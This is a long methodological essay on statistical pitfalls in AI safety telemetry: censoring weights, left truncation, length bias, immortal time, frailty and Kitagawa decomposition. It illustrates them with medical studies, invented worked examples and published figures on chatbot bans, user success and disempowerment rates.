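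The Fine–Gray model has two further weaknesses for telemetry. Fitting separate models for misuse, exit and bans can produce probabilities that add up to more than 100%, a problem that *Wild Bootstrap for Counting Process-Based Statistics* (2023) cites from earlier work. The model also cannot directly give the future risk of an account that is still active, because its risk set includes accounts that are already gone. For that, Putter and colleagues recommend a fresh analysis from each date of interest.

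This matters little when competing events are rare. One minus Kaplan–Meier overstates risk by at most about the share of accounts removed times the risk they would still have had. This bound helps check published figures. *Robotic vs. laparoscopic inguinal hernia repair in patients with chronic kidney disease* reports that Kaplan–Meier overstated complication rates by 1.1 to 1.9 percentage points and attributes this to deaths, which removed under 2% of patients. With complication rates of about 10% or less, deaths could explain only about 0.2 points, so most of the gap must have another cause.

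### Weighting the accounts that stay

Competing-event methods describe what happened while users were free to leave. To estimate what those who left would have done had they stayed, analysts use inverse-probability-of-censoring weighting, which gives more weight to remaining accounts that resemble the ones that left.

The medical precedent is *Correcting for Noncompliance and Dependent Censoring in an AIDS Clinical Trial* (Robins and Finkelstein, 2000). The trial compared two drugs for preventing a form of pneumonia, but many patients stopped their drug or switched to the other one. Robins and Finkelstein treated each of these patients as censored at that moment, and gave extra weight to patients with similar medical histories who had stayed on the same drug. They found evidence that one drug prolonged survival, which the ordinary comparison had not shown.

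For chatbot accounts the calculation has four steps:

1. For each account and period, record whether it stayed and what the company knew beforehand, such as refusals, complaints and amount of use.
2. Fit a logistic regression that predicts p, the chance of staying through the period, from that history.
3. Multiply each account's chances up to the current period and invert the product: w(t) = 1 / [p(1) × p(2) × … × p(t)].
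4. Calculate the hazard or the Kaplan–Meier curve with these weights in both the event count and the risk set.

In the following invented cohort, 200 of 1,000 accounts had a request refused in their first month. Some accounts left at the end of that month. The analyst wants to know what share of the 1,000 would have misused the service in the second month if all had stayed.

| | No refusal | Refusal | All |
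|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts in month one | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Stayed | 720 (90%) | 100 (50%) | 820 |
| Misused the service in month two | 18 | 20 | 38 |
| Weight | 1/0.9 = 1.11 | 1/0.5 = 2 | |
| Weighted accounts | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Weighted misuse | 20 | 40 | 60 |

The misuse rate is 38/820, or 4.6%, without weights and 6.0% with them. If, in the next cohort, 90% of the users who were refused stay and nothing else changes, the unweighted rate rises to 54/900, or 6.0%. That looks like a deterioration of almost a third, but the weighted rate stays at 6.0%.

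Weighting changes the estimated death rate only if the weights differ between patients. Lin and colleagues introduce the method with an example of 100 patients, 80 of whom go home, so each of the other 20 gets a weight of 5. Because these weights are equal, deaths and survivors all count five times and the death rate among the 20 stays the same. In their real data, the weights varied with age, treatment and other records. The weighted estimate of 30-day mortality was 22.8%, close to the true 24.0%, with a wide 95% interval of 14.6% to 30.2%.

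Large weights are one reason for such uncertainty. An account with a 50% chance of staying each month has a weight of 4 after two months and 64 after six. Lin and colleagues therefore used stabilized weights, whose numerator is the chance of staying predicted without the records that change over time. They also warn that ordinary software understates the standard errors because it doesn't account for uncertainty in the weights.

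Weighting fails when no similar accounts remain. If a company bans every account with three flags, no account with three flags is left to represent the banned ones, and regression cannot supply the missing information.

### Bounds and tipping points for unknown exits

Even with good records, weighting assumes that users who leave have the same future risk as users who stay and have the same recorded history. Law and Jackson (2015), in *Time-to-event studies*, call independent censoring "an untestable, often implausible assumption". A user who quits after a refusal may be more determined than one who accepts it, and the records may not show the difference.

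Worst-case bounds avoid the assumption. In the invented cohort, 180 accounts left. The misuse rate is 3.8% (38 in 1,000) if none of them would have misused the service and 21.8% (218 in 1,000) if all of them would have. A range this wide rarely supports a conclusion, but knowledge about the exits can narrow it. *Bounding causal effects with an unknown mixture of informative and non-informative missingness* develops bounds for data in which only some of the losses are informative. For example, if a random half of each group of leavers had left because a free trial expired, that half would resemble the stayers and the range would shrink to between 4.9% and 13.9%.

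A tipping-point analysis calculates how different the leavers must be from similar stayers to overturn a conclusion. Suppose that in an earlier cohort nobody left and 8.0% misused the service, so that the new cohort, at 6.0%, seems safer. If the new cohort's 180 leavers behaved like similar stayers, they would account for 22 cases of misuse. If their risk was δ times as high, the total would be 38 + 22δ. The apparent improvement disappears when δ is about 1.9, because the total then reaches 80 and matches the earlier cohort's rate. It is quite possible that people who quit over refusals were about twice as prone to misuse as similar stayers, so the evidence for an improvement is weak.

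*Tipping Point Sensitivity Analysis for Missing Data in Time-to-Event Endpoints* (Oodally, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a more elaborate version used in drug trials. The analyst fits a survival model, multiplies the hazard after dropout by δ, and simulates the missing event times repeatedly. The analyst then raises δ until the trial's result is no longer favorable. One example is a lung cancer trial in which patients knew which drug they would get. In the control group, 13% never took their assigned drug, compared with 1.2% of those offered the new one. Oodally and colleagues stress that such an imbalance causes bias only if the patients who left had a different prognosis from those who stayed.

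The best remedy is to find out what happened to the people who left. *Reduced All-Cause Mortality in the ETHOS Trial of Budesonide/Glycopyrrolate/Formoterol* reports that a three-drug inhaler reduced deaths among patients with chronic lung disease compared with a two-drug one. In the original data, the result would have lost statistical significance if the hazard of death after leaving the three-drug group had been six to seven times the hazard before. After the investigators traced missing patients until only 30 were unaccounted for, the hazard after leaving would have had to be more than 200 times the hazard before.

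### Published ban counts

Misuse telemetry is harder to follow up, and companies mostly publish counts of removals. Anthropic's half-yearly figures appear in *Platform Security* (2025), *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) and the January and July 2026 editions of the same page.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Overturned, as share of appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
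| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

Bans rose almost eightfold between the last two periods, but misuse may not have risen at all, because the number of bans also depends on detection and on how readily the company bans users. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* also lists grounds for a ban other than harmful requests, such as opening an account from an unsupported location. The 2025 pages mentioned only violations of the Usage Policy, while both 2026 pages add the terms of service and the policy on supported regions. This wider wording cannot explain the jump, because it was already in place for the earlier count of 1.45 million.

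The pages also don't give the number of users. *Anthropic's Claude Sees Record Subscriber Growth*, in the Free Press Journal, describes card-transaction data indicating that paid subscriptions more than doubled in early 2026. If the total number of users had also doubled, bans per user would still have risen about fourfold. But the data cover paying American customers, who are a poor guide to the accounts that get banned.

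Appeals also don't show how many bans were mistakes, because only 3.5% of the accounts banned in early 2026 appealed. If the rest were wrongly banned as often as the accounts that appealed, about 1.2 million bans were mistakes. If every wrongly banned user appealed and won, the number is only 42,000. The rise in successful appeals from 3% to 11% could come from less accurate bans, more lenient reviewers or different people appealing.

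Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, use ban counts as part of an index of AI incidents for insurers. They divide this index by an index of use and find that the ratio fell by more than 80% between 2023 and 2025. They acknowledge that bans increase with spending on detection and include prevented harms, and argue that counting prevented harms makes their finding conservative. That argument holds only if prevented harms became a larger share of the count, because scaling each series to its own starting value cancels any inflation that stays constant. When they left out public incidents and lawsuits, leaving only company disclosures, the ratio rose sharply. They attribute this partly to missing company data for 2023.

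### Replacement accounts

Bans are counted by account, and one person can have many accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes resellers that gave companies in China access to Claude through networks of fraudulent accounts. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it, and one network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once.

Suppose 10,000 ordinary people have one account each and never misuse a service, while 100 offenders each make one attempt a week. The company bans an offender's account after four weeks, and the offender immediately opens another. Over 52 weeks there are 5,200 attempts and 1,300 bans, and 11.5% of all accounts end in a ban. If the company bans after two weeks instead, there are 2,600 bans and the share rises to 20.6%, but the same 1% of people still make 5,200 attempts.

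If a banned user returns on a new account and the company doesn't link it to the old one, the person looks like a new user who misuses the service soon after signing up. Recent signup cohorts then seem more dangerous, and each ban seems to have ended someone's misuse. If the company links the accounts, an analyst can keep the person in the risk set after a ban and count repeated offenses with the mean cumulative function.

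Links between accounts also matter for individual cases. In a letter to Canada's AI minister, OpenAI's vice president of global policy wrote that in June 2025 the company had banned an account belonging to the perpetrator of the Tumbler Ridge attack (O'Leary, 2026). OpenAI has a system for detecting banned users who return, but it did not discover this person's second account until after the name became public. Account-level records would have shown one banned user and one unrelated user.

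Linking accounts introduces its own errors. People who share a device or payment card can look like one person, and careful offenders will use a different device and card for each account. The reseller networks also mixed unrelated customers' requests with the illicit traffic, so a single account may carry requests from many people.

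## Records that begin after the users did

Left truncation occurs when accounts enter the data only if they were still active when observation began. Accounts lost earlier are missing entirely, whereas a right-censored account appears in the data with the date it was last seen.

A company might switch on a safety classifier long after launch, delete the records of closed accounts, or sample only the accounts that are active today. Entry into a dataset can also depend on reaching a milestone. *Penalized regression for left‐truncated and right‐censored survival data* describes patients who join a study only after a genomic test, so anyone who dies before the test is missing. A dataset that starts with each account's first manual review would likewise omit accounts that closed before being reviewed.

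Suppose every account has a 2% chance of being banned each week, and banned accounts are removed from the records. About 2,860 accounts sign up in the same week, and logging begins 52 weeks later, when 1,000 are left. Over the next 26 weeks, the company bans 409 of these in 20,430 account-weeks, or 2.0% a week. An analyst who counts time from signup adds 52,000 account-weeks when none of the 1,000 could have been banned, because a banned account would not be in the data. The estimate drops to 409/72,430, or 0.56% a week.

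The size of this error depends on how long ago a cohort had signed up when logging began, so it can create a trend where there is none. Each cohort below has 1,000 accounts when logging begins, the same 2% hazard and 26 weeks of follow-up.

| Signed up before logging began | Bans | Account-weeks since signup | Weekly hazard, counted from signup | Weekly hazard, counted from first observation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
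| 52 weeks | 409 | 72,430 | 0.56% | 2.0% |
| 26 weeks | 409 | 46,430 | 0.88% | 2.0% |
| 13 weeks | 409 | 33,430 | 1.22% | 2.0% |
| 0 weeks | 409 | 20,430 | 2.0% | 2.0% |

Counted from signup, the newest accounts look about three and a half times as dangerous as the oldest.

Flags cause a different problem, because a flagged account usually stays open. If its first flag came before logging began, the next one looks like the first. An analyst can avoid this by counting all flags or by using only accounts that signed up after logging began.

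### Delayed entry

The correction is to let each account into the risk set only when its observation starts. The Kaplan–Meier formula otherwise stays the same, as *Estimating Baseline Survival Function in the Proportional Hazards Model Under Monotone Hazards* sets out:

S(t) = product of (1 − d(u)/n(u)) over all event times u up to t.

Here d(u) is the number of events at tenure u, and n(u) is the number of accounts under observation at that tenure. In this invented example, the event is a ban.

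| Account | Tenure when observation began (weeks) | Tenure when observation ended (weeks) | Banned |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 4 | yes |
| B | 1 | 10 | no |
| C | 3 | 9 | yes |
| D | 5 | 12 | no |
| E | 6 | 7 | yes |

The hazard is 1/3 at week 4, when only A, B and C are under observation. It is 1/4 at week 7, when the risk set is B, C, D and E, and 1/3 at week 9, when it is B, C and D. The share still unbanned is 2/3 × 3/4 × 2/3, or 33%. Ordinary Kaplan–Meier would also include D and E at week 4, before they were under observation, giving 4/5 × 3/4 × 2/3, or 40%.

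Alligon, Mahlaoui and Bouaziz (2024), in *Pitfalls in time-to-event analysis of registry data*, tested the correction for late entry on simulated survival times with a true median of 25. Late entry removed 42% of the cases. The ordinary estimate of the median was 31.25, and the corrected estimate was 24.44. In R, the correction only requires a start and stop time for each record instead of a single duration.

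The corrected curve doesn't cover tenures at which no accounts were observed. In the example with 1,000 accounts, it starts at week 52 and shows that 59% of year-old accounts are still unbanned at week 78. Applying the 2% hazard to the first year would be a guess.

Alligon and colleagues warn that small early risk sets are another weakness. If the company had banned account A in week 1, when no other account was under observation, the hazard would have been 1 in 1, and the curve would have dropped to zero and stayed there. Starting the curve at a tenure with a reasonably large risk set avoids this, but the curve then describes only accounts that lasted that long.

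### Testing whether entry time is related to risk

Delayed-entry methods assume that accounts entering observation at a given tenure have the same future hazard as accounts of that tenure already under observation. This assumption fails if, for example, the company starts logging an account because someone complained about it.

Choi, Tsai and Paik (2017), in *A general class of quasi-independence tests for left-truncated right-censored data*, explain that the methods need only quasi-independence, meaning that entry time and event time are independent within the range where both can be observed. This assumption can be tested, unlike independent censoring. An ordinary correlation cannot test it, because an account that enters at week 50 cannot have an event before week 50, so the two times are correlated even when risk is unrelated to entry.

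Conditional Kendall's tau solves this by using only comparable pairs of accounts. Both accounts in a pair must have been under observation at some common tenure, and the one whose observation ended at the lower tenure must have had the event. With L for tenure at entry, T for tenure at the end of observation and V for the number of comparable pairs,

τ = (1/V) × sum of sign(Lᵢ − Lⱼ) × sign(Tᵢ − Tⱼ) over all comparable pairs.

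A pair scores +1 if the account that entered later also lasted longer, and −1 if it had the event first. Under quasi-independence, the expected average score is zero. Seven of the ten pairs in the five-account table are comparable. A–B, A–C and C–D score +1, while B–C, B–E, C–E and D–E score −1, so τ is −1/7, or about −0.14. Seven pairs are far too few to conclude anything, but a clearly negative value in a large dataset would mean that late entrants were riskier, as with the complaints. If logging starts on one date for everyone, tenure at entry depends only on the signup date, so the test compares signup cohorts.

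*Robust inverse probability weighted estimators for doubly truncated Cox regression* applies this check to data on AIDS incubation times. τ was 0.06 for children, 0.04 for adults and 0.12 for the elderly. The joint p-value was 0.05, which is not strong evidence against the assumption, according to the paper. With millions of accounts, even a τ of 0.04 would be highly significant, so the size of τ matters more than its p-value.

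τ can be zero even when the variables are dependent, because positive and negative pairs can cancel. *A kernel test for quasi-independence* (2020) proposes an alternative test based on a more general measure of dependence. No test can use accounts that disappeared before observation began.

If the assumption fails overall, it may still hold within groups. *Estimating survival parameters under conditionally independent left truncation* covers cases where entry is unrelated to survival among people with the same characteristics at the start. For instance, a company might begin logging business accounts earlier than personal ones, and business accounts might be safer. The analyst can estimate a survival curve for each account type, then average the curves, weighting each by that type's share of signups. Weighting by share of logged accounts would be wrong because the riskier type lost more of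 its accounts before logging began.

### Snapshots overrepresent long-lived accounts

A sample of today's active accounts has a particular kind of left truncation called length bias. With steady signups, an account's chance of being in the sample is proportional to how long it lasts. If half of all accounts last 10 weeks and half last 100, a snapshot contains ten long-lived accounts for every short-lived one. The average lifetime of the accounts in it is 92 weeks, although the true average is 55. In general,

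average lifetime in a snapshot = μ + σ²/μ,

where μ is the true average lifetime and σ² its variance.

Growth weakens the bias, because more of the accounts in the snapshot are recent. If signups in this example grow by 5% a week, the snapshot average is 74 weeks. When growth stops, the average climbs to 92 weeks, so users seem to have become more loyal.

The best-known medical example is *A Reevaluation of the Duration of Survival After the Onset of Dementia* (Wolfson, Wolfson and colleagues, 2001). A Canadian study had screened 10,263 people aged 65 or older. Wolfson and colleagues used the records of 821 who already had dementia, established when their symptoms had begun, and followed them for five years. Median survival from onset was 6.6 years before correction for length bias and 3.3 years after it (95% interval 2.7 to 4.0). The uncorrected figure was too high because people whose illness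 progressed quickly had often died before the screening.

A study that follows healthy people until they develop dementia avoids the problem. NEJM Clinician summarizes one from England and Wales, in which 438 of 13,004 older people developed dementia over 14 years. Their median survival was 4.5 years. This supports the direction of the Canadian correction, though perhaps not its full size, because the two groups may have differed in age, which strongly affects survival after dementia.

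Wolfson and colleagues also cite earlier findings that patients who had been ill longer at their first visit had a better prognosis. These patients had already outlived those who declined fastest, so their better prognosis doesn't mean that long illness is protective. The same selection can make long-standing users of a chatbot look better than new ones.

### Immortal time

Left truncation can also arise inside a complete dataset when an analyst defines a group by a later event. *Immortal time bias in pharmaco-epidemiology* (2008), by Suissa, defines immortal time as follow-up time during which the outcome could not occur because of how the study defines exposure. Epidemiologists first identified the bias in the 1970s in studies of heart transplants, where patients had to survive the wait to count as recipients. Alligon and colleagues describe a study that found Academy Award winners lived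 almost four years longer than other performers. Winners had to live long enough to win, and a reanalysis found no significant difference.

The same mistake can make a new model look safer than an identical old one. Suppose 10,000 accounts start on the old model with a 2% weekly chance of a ban. After 13 weeks, half of the 7,690 accounts still active switch to the new model. The analyst stops the records at week 26 and labels each account by whether it ever switched.

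| Grouping | Bans | Account-weeks | Weekly hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts that ever switched | 888 | 94,400 | 0.94% |
| Accounts that never switched | 3,198 | 109,900 | 2.91% |
| Weeks on the new model | 888 | 44,400 | 2.0% |
| Weeks on the old model | 3,198 | 159,900 | 2.0% |

The new model seems to cut the hazard by two-thirds when the data are grouped by account, because this grouping credits it with the 13 weeks that every switching account first had to survive on the old model. Assigning each week to the model in use at the time removes the difference. Suissa found that the bias grows in proportion to the immortal time and is larger when the hazard falls over time.

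### The new-user design

An analyst can avoid left truncation by following everyone from the start. Ray (2003), in *Evaluating Medication Effects Outside of Clinical Trials*, calls this the new-user design. It includes only people who begin a drug during the study, after a minimum period without it, and follows them from the first day of treatment.

Ray illustrates the bias with hormone replacement therapy. Suppose the rate of serious heart disease is 10 per 1,000 women per year in the first year of treatment, 2 per 1,000 in later years, and 4 per 1,000 among women who don't take hormones. Over four years, 4,000 new users would have 52 events in 10,000 person-years, or 5.2 per 1,000, so the treatment looks slightly harmful. Including 10,000 women who had already taken hormones for more than a year adds 80 events and 40,000 person-years. This lowers the rate to 2.6 per 1,000 and makes the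 treatment look protective.

Ray explains that adjusting for how long each woman had taken hormones is not enough, because the data still lack women with the same length of use who had stopped after an early heart attack. *Negative-Control Calibration and E-Value Bounding of Cancer-Survivor Mortality Contrasts* makes the same point about cancer survivors who entered a survey a median of eight years after diagnosis. It measures time from the survey examination rather than from diagnosis, and runs a second set of models with delayed entry.

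Ray's second concern is that a drug may already have changed the characteristics researchers want to adjust for. Hormones change cholesterol, for example, so adjusting for cholesterol measured during treatment could remove part of the drug's effect. In the new-user design, researchers measure these characteristics just before treatment starts. How much people use a chatbot, and for which tasks, may likewise depend on their earlier experience with the model.

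In telemetry, the design means following every account from its first day, including those that close within a week. Instead of requiring a period without treatment, researchers check that the person had no earlier account, which is hard to do for banned users who return under another name. Companies usually record signup dates automatically, so the design is easier for them to use than for medical researchers. The main drawback is the wait, because researchers must follow new accounts for two years before they can learn anything from them about two-year-old accounts.

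### High-risk users leave first

Even with every account under observation from signup, the average hazard can fall because the riskiest accounts leave first. Suppose half of all accounts have a 5% weekly hazard of a ban and half have 0.5%. After t weeks, the high-risk share of the remaining accounts is

e^(−0.05t) / (e^(−0.05t) + e^(−0.005t)).

| Weeks since signup | High-risk share of remaining accounts | Average weekly hazard |
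|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2.75% |
| 26 | 24% | 1.57% |
| 52 | 9% | 0.90% |

The average hazard falls by two-thirds in a year, although no account's hazard has changed. Adjusting for delayed entry doesn't remove this effect. If observation begins at week 52, the adjusted estimate of 0.90% is correct for the accounts that remain but too low for new accounts.

Depletion can also hide a deterioration. If every account's hazard doubles at week 26, the average hazard rises from 1.57% to 3.13% but falls to 1.26% by week 52. An analyst who compared only the averages just before week 26 and at week 52 would report an improvement.

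Statisticians call such unmeasured differences in risk frailty. In the usual model, each account's hazard is a baseline hazard h₀(t) multiplied by its own constant factor. If these factors follow a gamma distribution with mean 1 and variance θ, the average hazard among the remaining accounts is

h(t) = h₀(t) / (1 + θH₀(t)),

where H₀(t) is the baseline hazard added up to time t. A baseline of 2.75% a week and a θ of 0.67 give the same initial average and variance as the two groups above. The average then falls to 1.9% at week 26 and 1.4% at week 52, a much slower decline than in the table. The speed of depletion therefore depends on the whole distribution of risk, which analysts rarely know.

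A falling hazard of first events is equally consistent with depletion and real improvement. Repeated events can help separate the two. A flagged account stays open, so an analyst can compare its flag rate with its own earlier rate. Under pure depletion, each account's rate stays flat.

Depletion also affects comparisons between groups, even in a randomized test. Suppose a company randomly assigns new accounts to two model versions, and the worse version doubles every account's hazard of a ban. The hazard ratio falls from 2.0 at the start to 1.14 at week 26, because the worse version has lost its high-risk accounts faster. *The built-in selection bias of hazard ratios formalized using structural causal models* describes this as a loss of randomization among survivors. Comparing the share of all starting accounts banned by week 26 avoids the problem. That share is 42% for the better version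 and 58% for the worse one.

Hernán made this argument famous in 2010, using the Women's Health Initiative, a large American trial of combined hormone therapy. The trial's hazard ratio for coronary heart disease fell from 1.81 in the first year to about 0.70 after six years. Hernán argued that it fell because hormones had caused early heart disease in the most susceptible women, so the women still at risk in the hormone group were healthier than those in the placebo group. If so, the lower ratio doesn't show that a harmful treatment became protective.

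Abrahamowicz, Beauchamp and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the hazards of hazard ratios through simulations and case studies*, tested whether depletion could produce numbers like these. They simulated trials with about 16,600 women, 335 heart disease events and a true hazard ratio that stayed at 1.81. Even when some women had 25 times the hazard of others, none of 6,000 simulated trials ended with a ratio as low as 0.70. Only 2% of the women had an event, so events could have removed few susceptible women from the risk set. The decline probably owes more to women stopping treatment, as 42% of the hormone group did. The 0.70 estimate was also imprecise, with a 95% interval from 0.42 to 1.14.

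Hernán's mechanism has a larger effect when the event is common. In the two-group example, 58% of accounts get a ban within a year. If both hazards were a hundred times smaller, the average hazard would fall by only about 1% over the year. Depletion can therefore distort trends in common events, such as first flags, far more than trends in rare ones. But if high-risk users also leave faster for other reasons, such as losing interest, the average hazard can fall however rare the event is.

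### Do experienced Claude users succeed more often?

*Learning curves*, the March edition of Anthropic's Economic Index (2026), compared Claude users who had signed up at least six months earlier with everyone else, using a sample of one million conversations from February 5 to 12, 2026. The longer-standing users were about 5 percentage points more likely to have a successful conversation. The gap was about 3 points within the same narrowly defined task, and about 4 with further controls for the model, type of use and country. PPC Land reported raw success rates of 73.1% and 66.7%, a gap of 6.4 points.

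Anthropic suggests that people may learn to use Claude better through practice. The Decoder dropped the uncertainty and reported that getting good results is a skill that improves with practice. Anthropic acknowledges that early adopters may be more technical, and that the data leave out people who signed up a year ago and have since stopped using Claude. It argues that its controls rule out simple versions of these explanations, such as experienced users bringing easier tasks.

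The controls rule out that version, but they cannot correct for the absence of users who left. The sample includes only accounts that were active when it was taken, so comparing users on the same task still means comparing survivors with newcomers. Ray makes the same objection to adjusting for the length of earlier treatment.

Survivorship alone could produce a gap of this size. Suppose half of all new users succeed in 79% of their conversations and half in 55%, whatever the task, and nobody ever improves. The average is 67%. If 60% of the first group and 30% of the second are still active six months later, and all are equally active, the average among those who remain is 71%, the same 4-point gap as in the analysis with full controls. These retention rates are invented, but people for whom a product often fails could plausibly be half as likely to keep using it.

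Other results in the same report also suggest that the users themselves differ. The schooling needed to understand a user's prompts rises by almost one year for every additional year since signup. This may be because better-educated users joined earlier or stayed longer, which is a simpler explanation than people learning to write more sophisticated prompts. Newcomers in February may also have been unusual, because Anthropic's Super Bowl advertising brought in many first-time users, according to PPC Land.

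However, the controls may hide some learning. If experience teaches people which tasks Claude does well and which model to choose, comparing users within the same task and model leaves out that part of the benefit. The success measure is also uncertain, because Anthropic produces such measures by asking Claude about anonymized transcripts (*Economic primitives*, January edition, 2026). Experienced users might state their goals more clearly, which could make success easier for Claude to recognize even if the results were no better.

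Records that follow the same accounts from signup, including those that later close, could distinguish survivorship from learning. In the survivorship example, users who will still be active after six months already succeed 71% of the time in their first month, compared with 64% for those who will leave, and neither rate changes. If learning were the whole explanation, both groups would start at 67% and those who stayed would climb to 71%. Both effects may well contribute, and the first-month gap would show how much of the difference existed before anyone had time to learn.

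Some users may stay because their first few conversations happened to go well, which would exaggerate the first-month gap in this comparison. Users whose results get worse may quit, so a rise among those who stay can overstate learning unless the analyst weights them to represent similar users who left. Claude also changed during those six months, so the comparison should use the same model version throughout. The June edition of the index now includes monthly aggregates (Anthropic, 2026), but following individual accounts requires the company's own records.

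An experiment would give stronger evidence about skill. Anthropic could teach a random half of new users to work as experienced users do, for example by revising a draft with Claude over several turns instead of handing over the whole task. It could then compare the two groups' success over the next few days, before many people had left.

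## When the mix of users and tasks changes

Even if a company follows every account from signup and nobody leaves, the overall rate of flagged conversations can change without any drift in the model's behavior, because the rate is an average over different kinds of conversation and their mix can change.

In the following example, a classifier flags 0.5% of coding conversations and 8% of personal ones. A gap of this size is realistic. In a week of ordinary Claude traffic in December 2025, Sharma and colleagues found moderate or severe disempowerment potential in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but under 1% of those about software development.

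| | Personal share | Coding flagged | Personal flagged | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting month | 10% | 0.5% | 8% | 1.25% |
| Only the mix changes | 20% | 0.5% | 8% | 2.0% |
| The mix changes and the model improves | 20% | 0.375% | 6% | 1.5% |

In the second row, the overall rate rises by 60%, although the model behaves as it did before in each kind of conversation. In the third row, the model has improved by a quarter in both groups, but the overall rate is still higher than at the start. With the personal share doubled, the model would have to improve by 37.5% in both groups to bring the rate back to 1.25%.

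This is Simpson's paradox, in which a trend found within every group reverses when the groups are combined. It can also hide a deterioration. If the personal share falls from 20% to 10% while the rate in each group rises by a quarter, the overall rate falls from 2.0% to 1.6%.

### Direct standardization

Direct standardization recalculates each month's rate as if the mix had stayed fixed:

standardized rate in month t = Σ wₖ × rₖ(t),

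where wₖ is group k's share in a chosen reference mix and rₖ(t) is its rate in month t. With the starting month as the reference, the third row gives 0.9 × 0.375% + 0.1 × 6% = 0.94%. Compared with 1.25%, that is a fall of a quarter, which is exactly the improvement in the model.

For burden, the unadjusted 1.5% is still the right figure.

### The Kitagawa decomposition

A company may also want to know how much of a change came from the mix and how much from behavior. The usual method comes from a 1955 paper by Evelyn Kitagawa, a sociologist and demographer at the University of Chicago. Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025), in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*, give her formula, which in the terms used here is

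mix part = Σ (average of the group's two rates) × (change in its share)

behavior part = Σ (average of the group's two shares) × (change in its rate).

Between the first and third rows of the example, in percentage points:

| | Mix part | Behavior part |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 0.4375 × (−0.10) = −0.04 | 0.85 × (−0.125) = −0.11 |
| Personal | 7 × 0.10 = +0.70 | 0.15 × (−2) = −0.30 |
| Total | +0.66 | −0.41 |

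The two totals add up to the observed change of +0.25 points only because of the averaging. Without it, the new mix would add 0.75 points at the starting rates and the improved model would remove 0.31 at the starting mix, for a total of +0.44. The −0.19 difference between that total and the observed change is an interaction, because the improvement prevents more flags when there are more personal conversations. The version above gives half of the interaction to each part, but Kitagawa also developed a version that reports it separately.

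Oaxaca and Sierminska point out that the method needs only each group's share and rate, not individual records. A company could therefore publish a monthly table of these figures, and outsiders could do the decomposition without seeing any conversations.

However, the groups must not overlap. Anthropic estimates that about 40% of Claude conversations in that December week concerned software development, 38% education and careers, and 26% business and finance. These three shares alone add up to more than 100% because one conversation can belong to several domains. An analyst would first have to assign each conversation to a single main domain.

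The "behavior part" may also include more than behavior, because it is whatever the mix of measured groups does not explain. *The changing epidemiology of infection-associated mortality in Alzheimer's disease* applies the method to deaths among women and men, describes it as arithmetic, and warns that it does not by itself identify a mechanism.

### COVID-19 deaths in Italy and China

A well-known recent case of Simpson's paradox in medicine comes from the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic. *Simpson's paradox in Covid-19 case fatality rates* (von Kügelgen, Gresele and Schölkopf, 2020) compares the share of confirmed cases that had ended in death in China by February 17 and in Italy by March 9.

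| | China | Italy |
|---|---|---|
| All ages | 2.3% | 4.4% |
| 60–69 | 3.6% | 2.5% |
| 70–79 | 8.0% | 6.4% |
| 80 and over | 14.8% | 13.2% |
| Share of cases aged 70 or over | 12% | 41% |

Fatality was no higher in Italy than in China in any age group, yet it was almost twice as high overall because people with confirmed cases in Italy were much older. Applying Italy's age-specific rates to China's age mix would have lowered China's overall fatality by 0.8 points. Applying China's rates to Italy's age mix would have raised it by 3.3 points. These two changes do not add up to the actual difference of 2.2 points, again because of the interaction. A Kitagawa decomposition of the same counts attributes +3.1 points to the difference in age mix and −0.9 points to differences in fatality within age groups.

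The pattern also appeared beyond these two countries. Von Kügelgen and colleagues made 132 such comparisons among eleven countries and a cruise ship. In 64 of them, the age mix and the age-specific rates pushed overall fatality in opposite directions.

*Monitoring trends and differences in COVID-19 case-fatality rates using decomposition methods* (Dudel, Riffe and colleagues, 2020) applies Kitagawa's method to changes over time, which is closer to the problem with AI telemetry. In Italy, the case-fatality rate rose from 4.3% on March 9 to 14.0% on June 30, and over 90% of the rise came from higher fatality within age groups. In Germany, it rose from 1.8% on March 21 to 4.6% on June 30, and almost 99% of the rise came from a shift toward older cases. A chart of the overall rates would show both increases but not that their causes differed.

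Even in Italy, higher fatality within age groups does not prove that patients received worse care. Von Kügelgen and colleagues note that hospitals in the north were reportedly close to collapse in March. But Dudel and colleagues point out that fatality also rises when new cases slow while people infected earlier continue to die. This is right-censoring, as in the early SARS figures, and standardizing by age does not remove it, so its effect is counted in the behavior part. The same would happen to an AI company that standardized by topic but counted new accounts as if their histories were complete.

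### The rise in disempowerment potential

The trend Sharma and colleagues found in Claude conversations shows how far such a check can go on real AI data. They would have preferred to use ordinary conversations, but Anthropic keeps those only for a limited time. It keeps a conversation longer if the user clicks thumbs up or thumbs down, which shares the full text with Anthropic.

Sharma and colleagues sampled 563,612 rated conversations, about 42,857 for each month from October 2024 to October 2025 and 6,475 from an incomplete November. Because the full months had samples of equal size, growth in the number of ratings could not create a trend. A small model first screened out conversations in which disempowerment was hardly relevant, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then graded the rest from "none" to "severe" for their potential to distort beliefs, value judgments and actions.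 It also graded "amplifying factors", such as emotional attachment to the AI or a user's vulnerability. The study used the same classifiers for every month, so a change of classifier cannot explain the rise.

Even after the rise around June 2025, the share of conversations with moderate or severe potential stayed below 10%. Vulnerability rose the most of the amplifying factors, and moderate vulnerability reached about 4% of conversations by November. Signs that users had actually adopted false beliefs reached about 1% in August and then partly declined.

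The overall rate may have risen partly because the topics changed. The six domains with the highest rates, among them mental health and personal relationships, all became more common in the rated conversations, while software development became less common. This shift would raise the overall rate even if the rate within each domain stayed the same, as in the second row of the first table. But Sharma and colleagues found that the rates within the high-risk domains rose too, so the mix of domains can't be the only cause. Their finding doesn't show how much the mix contributed, but a Kitagawa decomposition could if each conversation were assigned to a single domain.

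The rise probably extended beyond personal topics. Sharma and colleagues correlated each domain's monthly share of conversations with its monthly rate of disempowerment potential. For software development, the correlation was −0.92. Since that domain's share was falling, its rate must have tended to rise, so an explanation that applies only to people with personal problems is incomplete.
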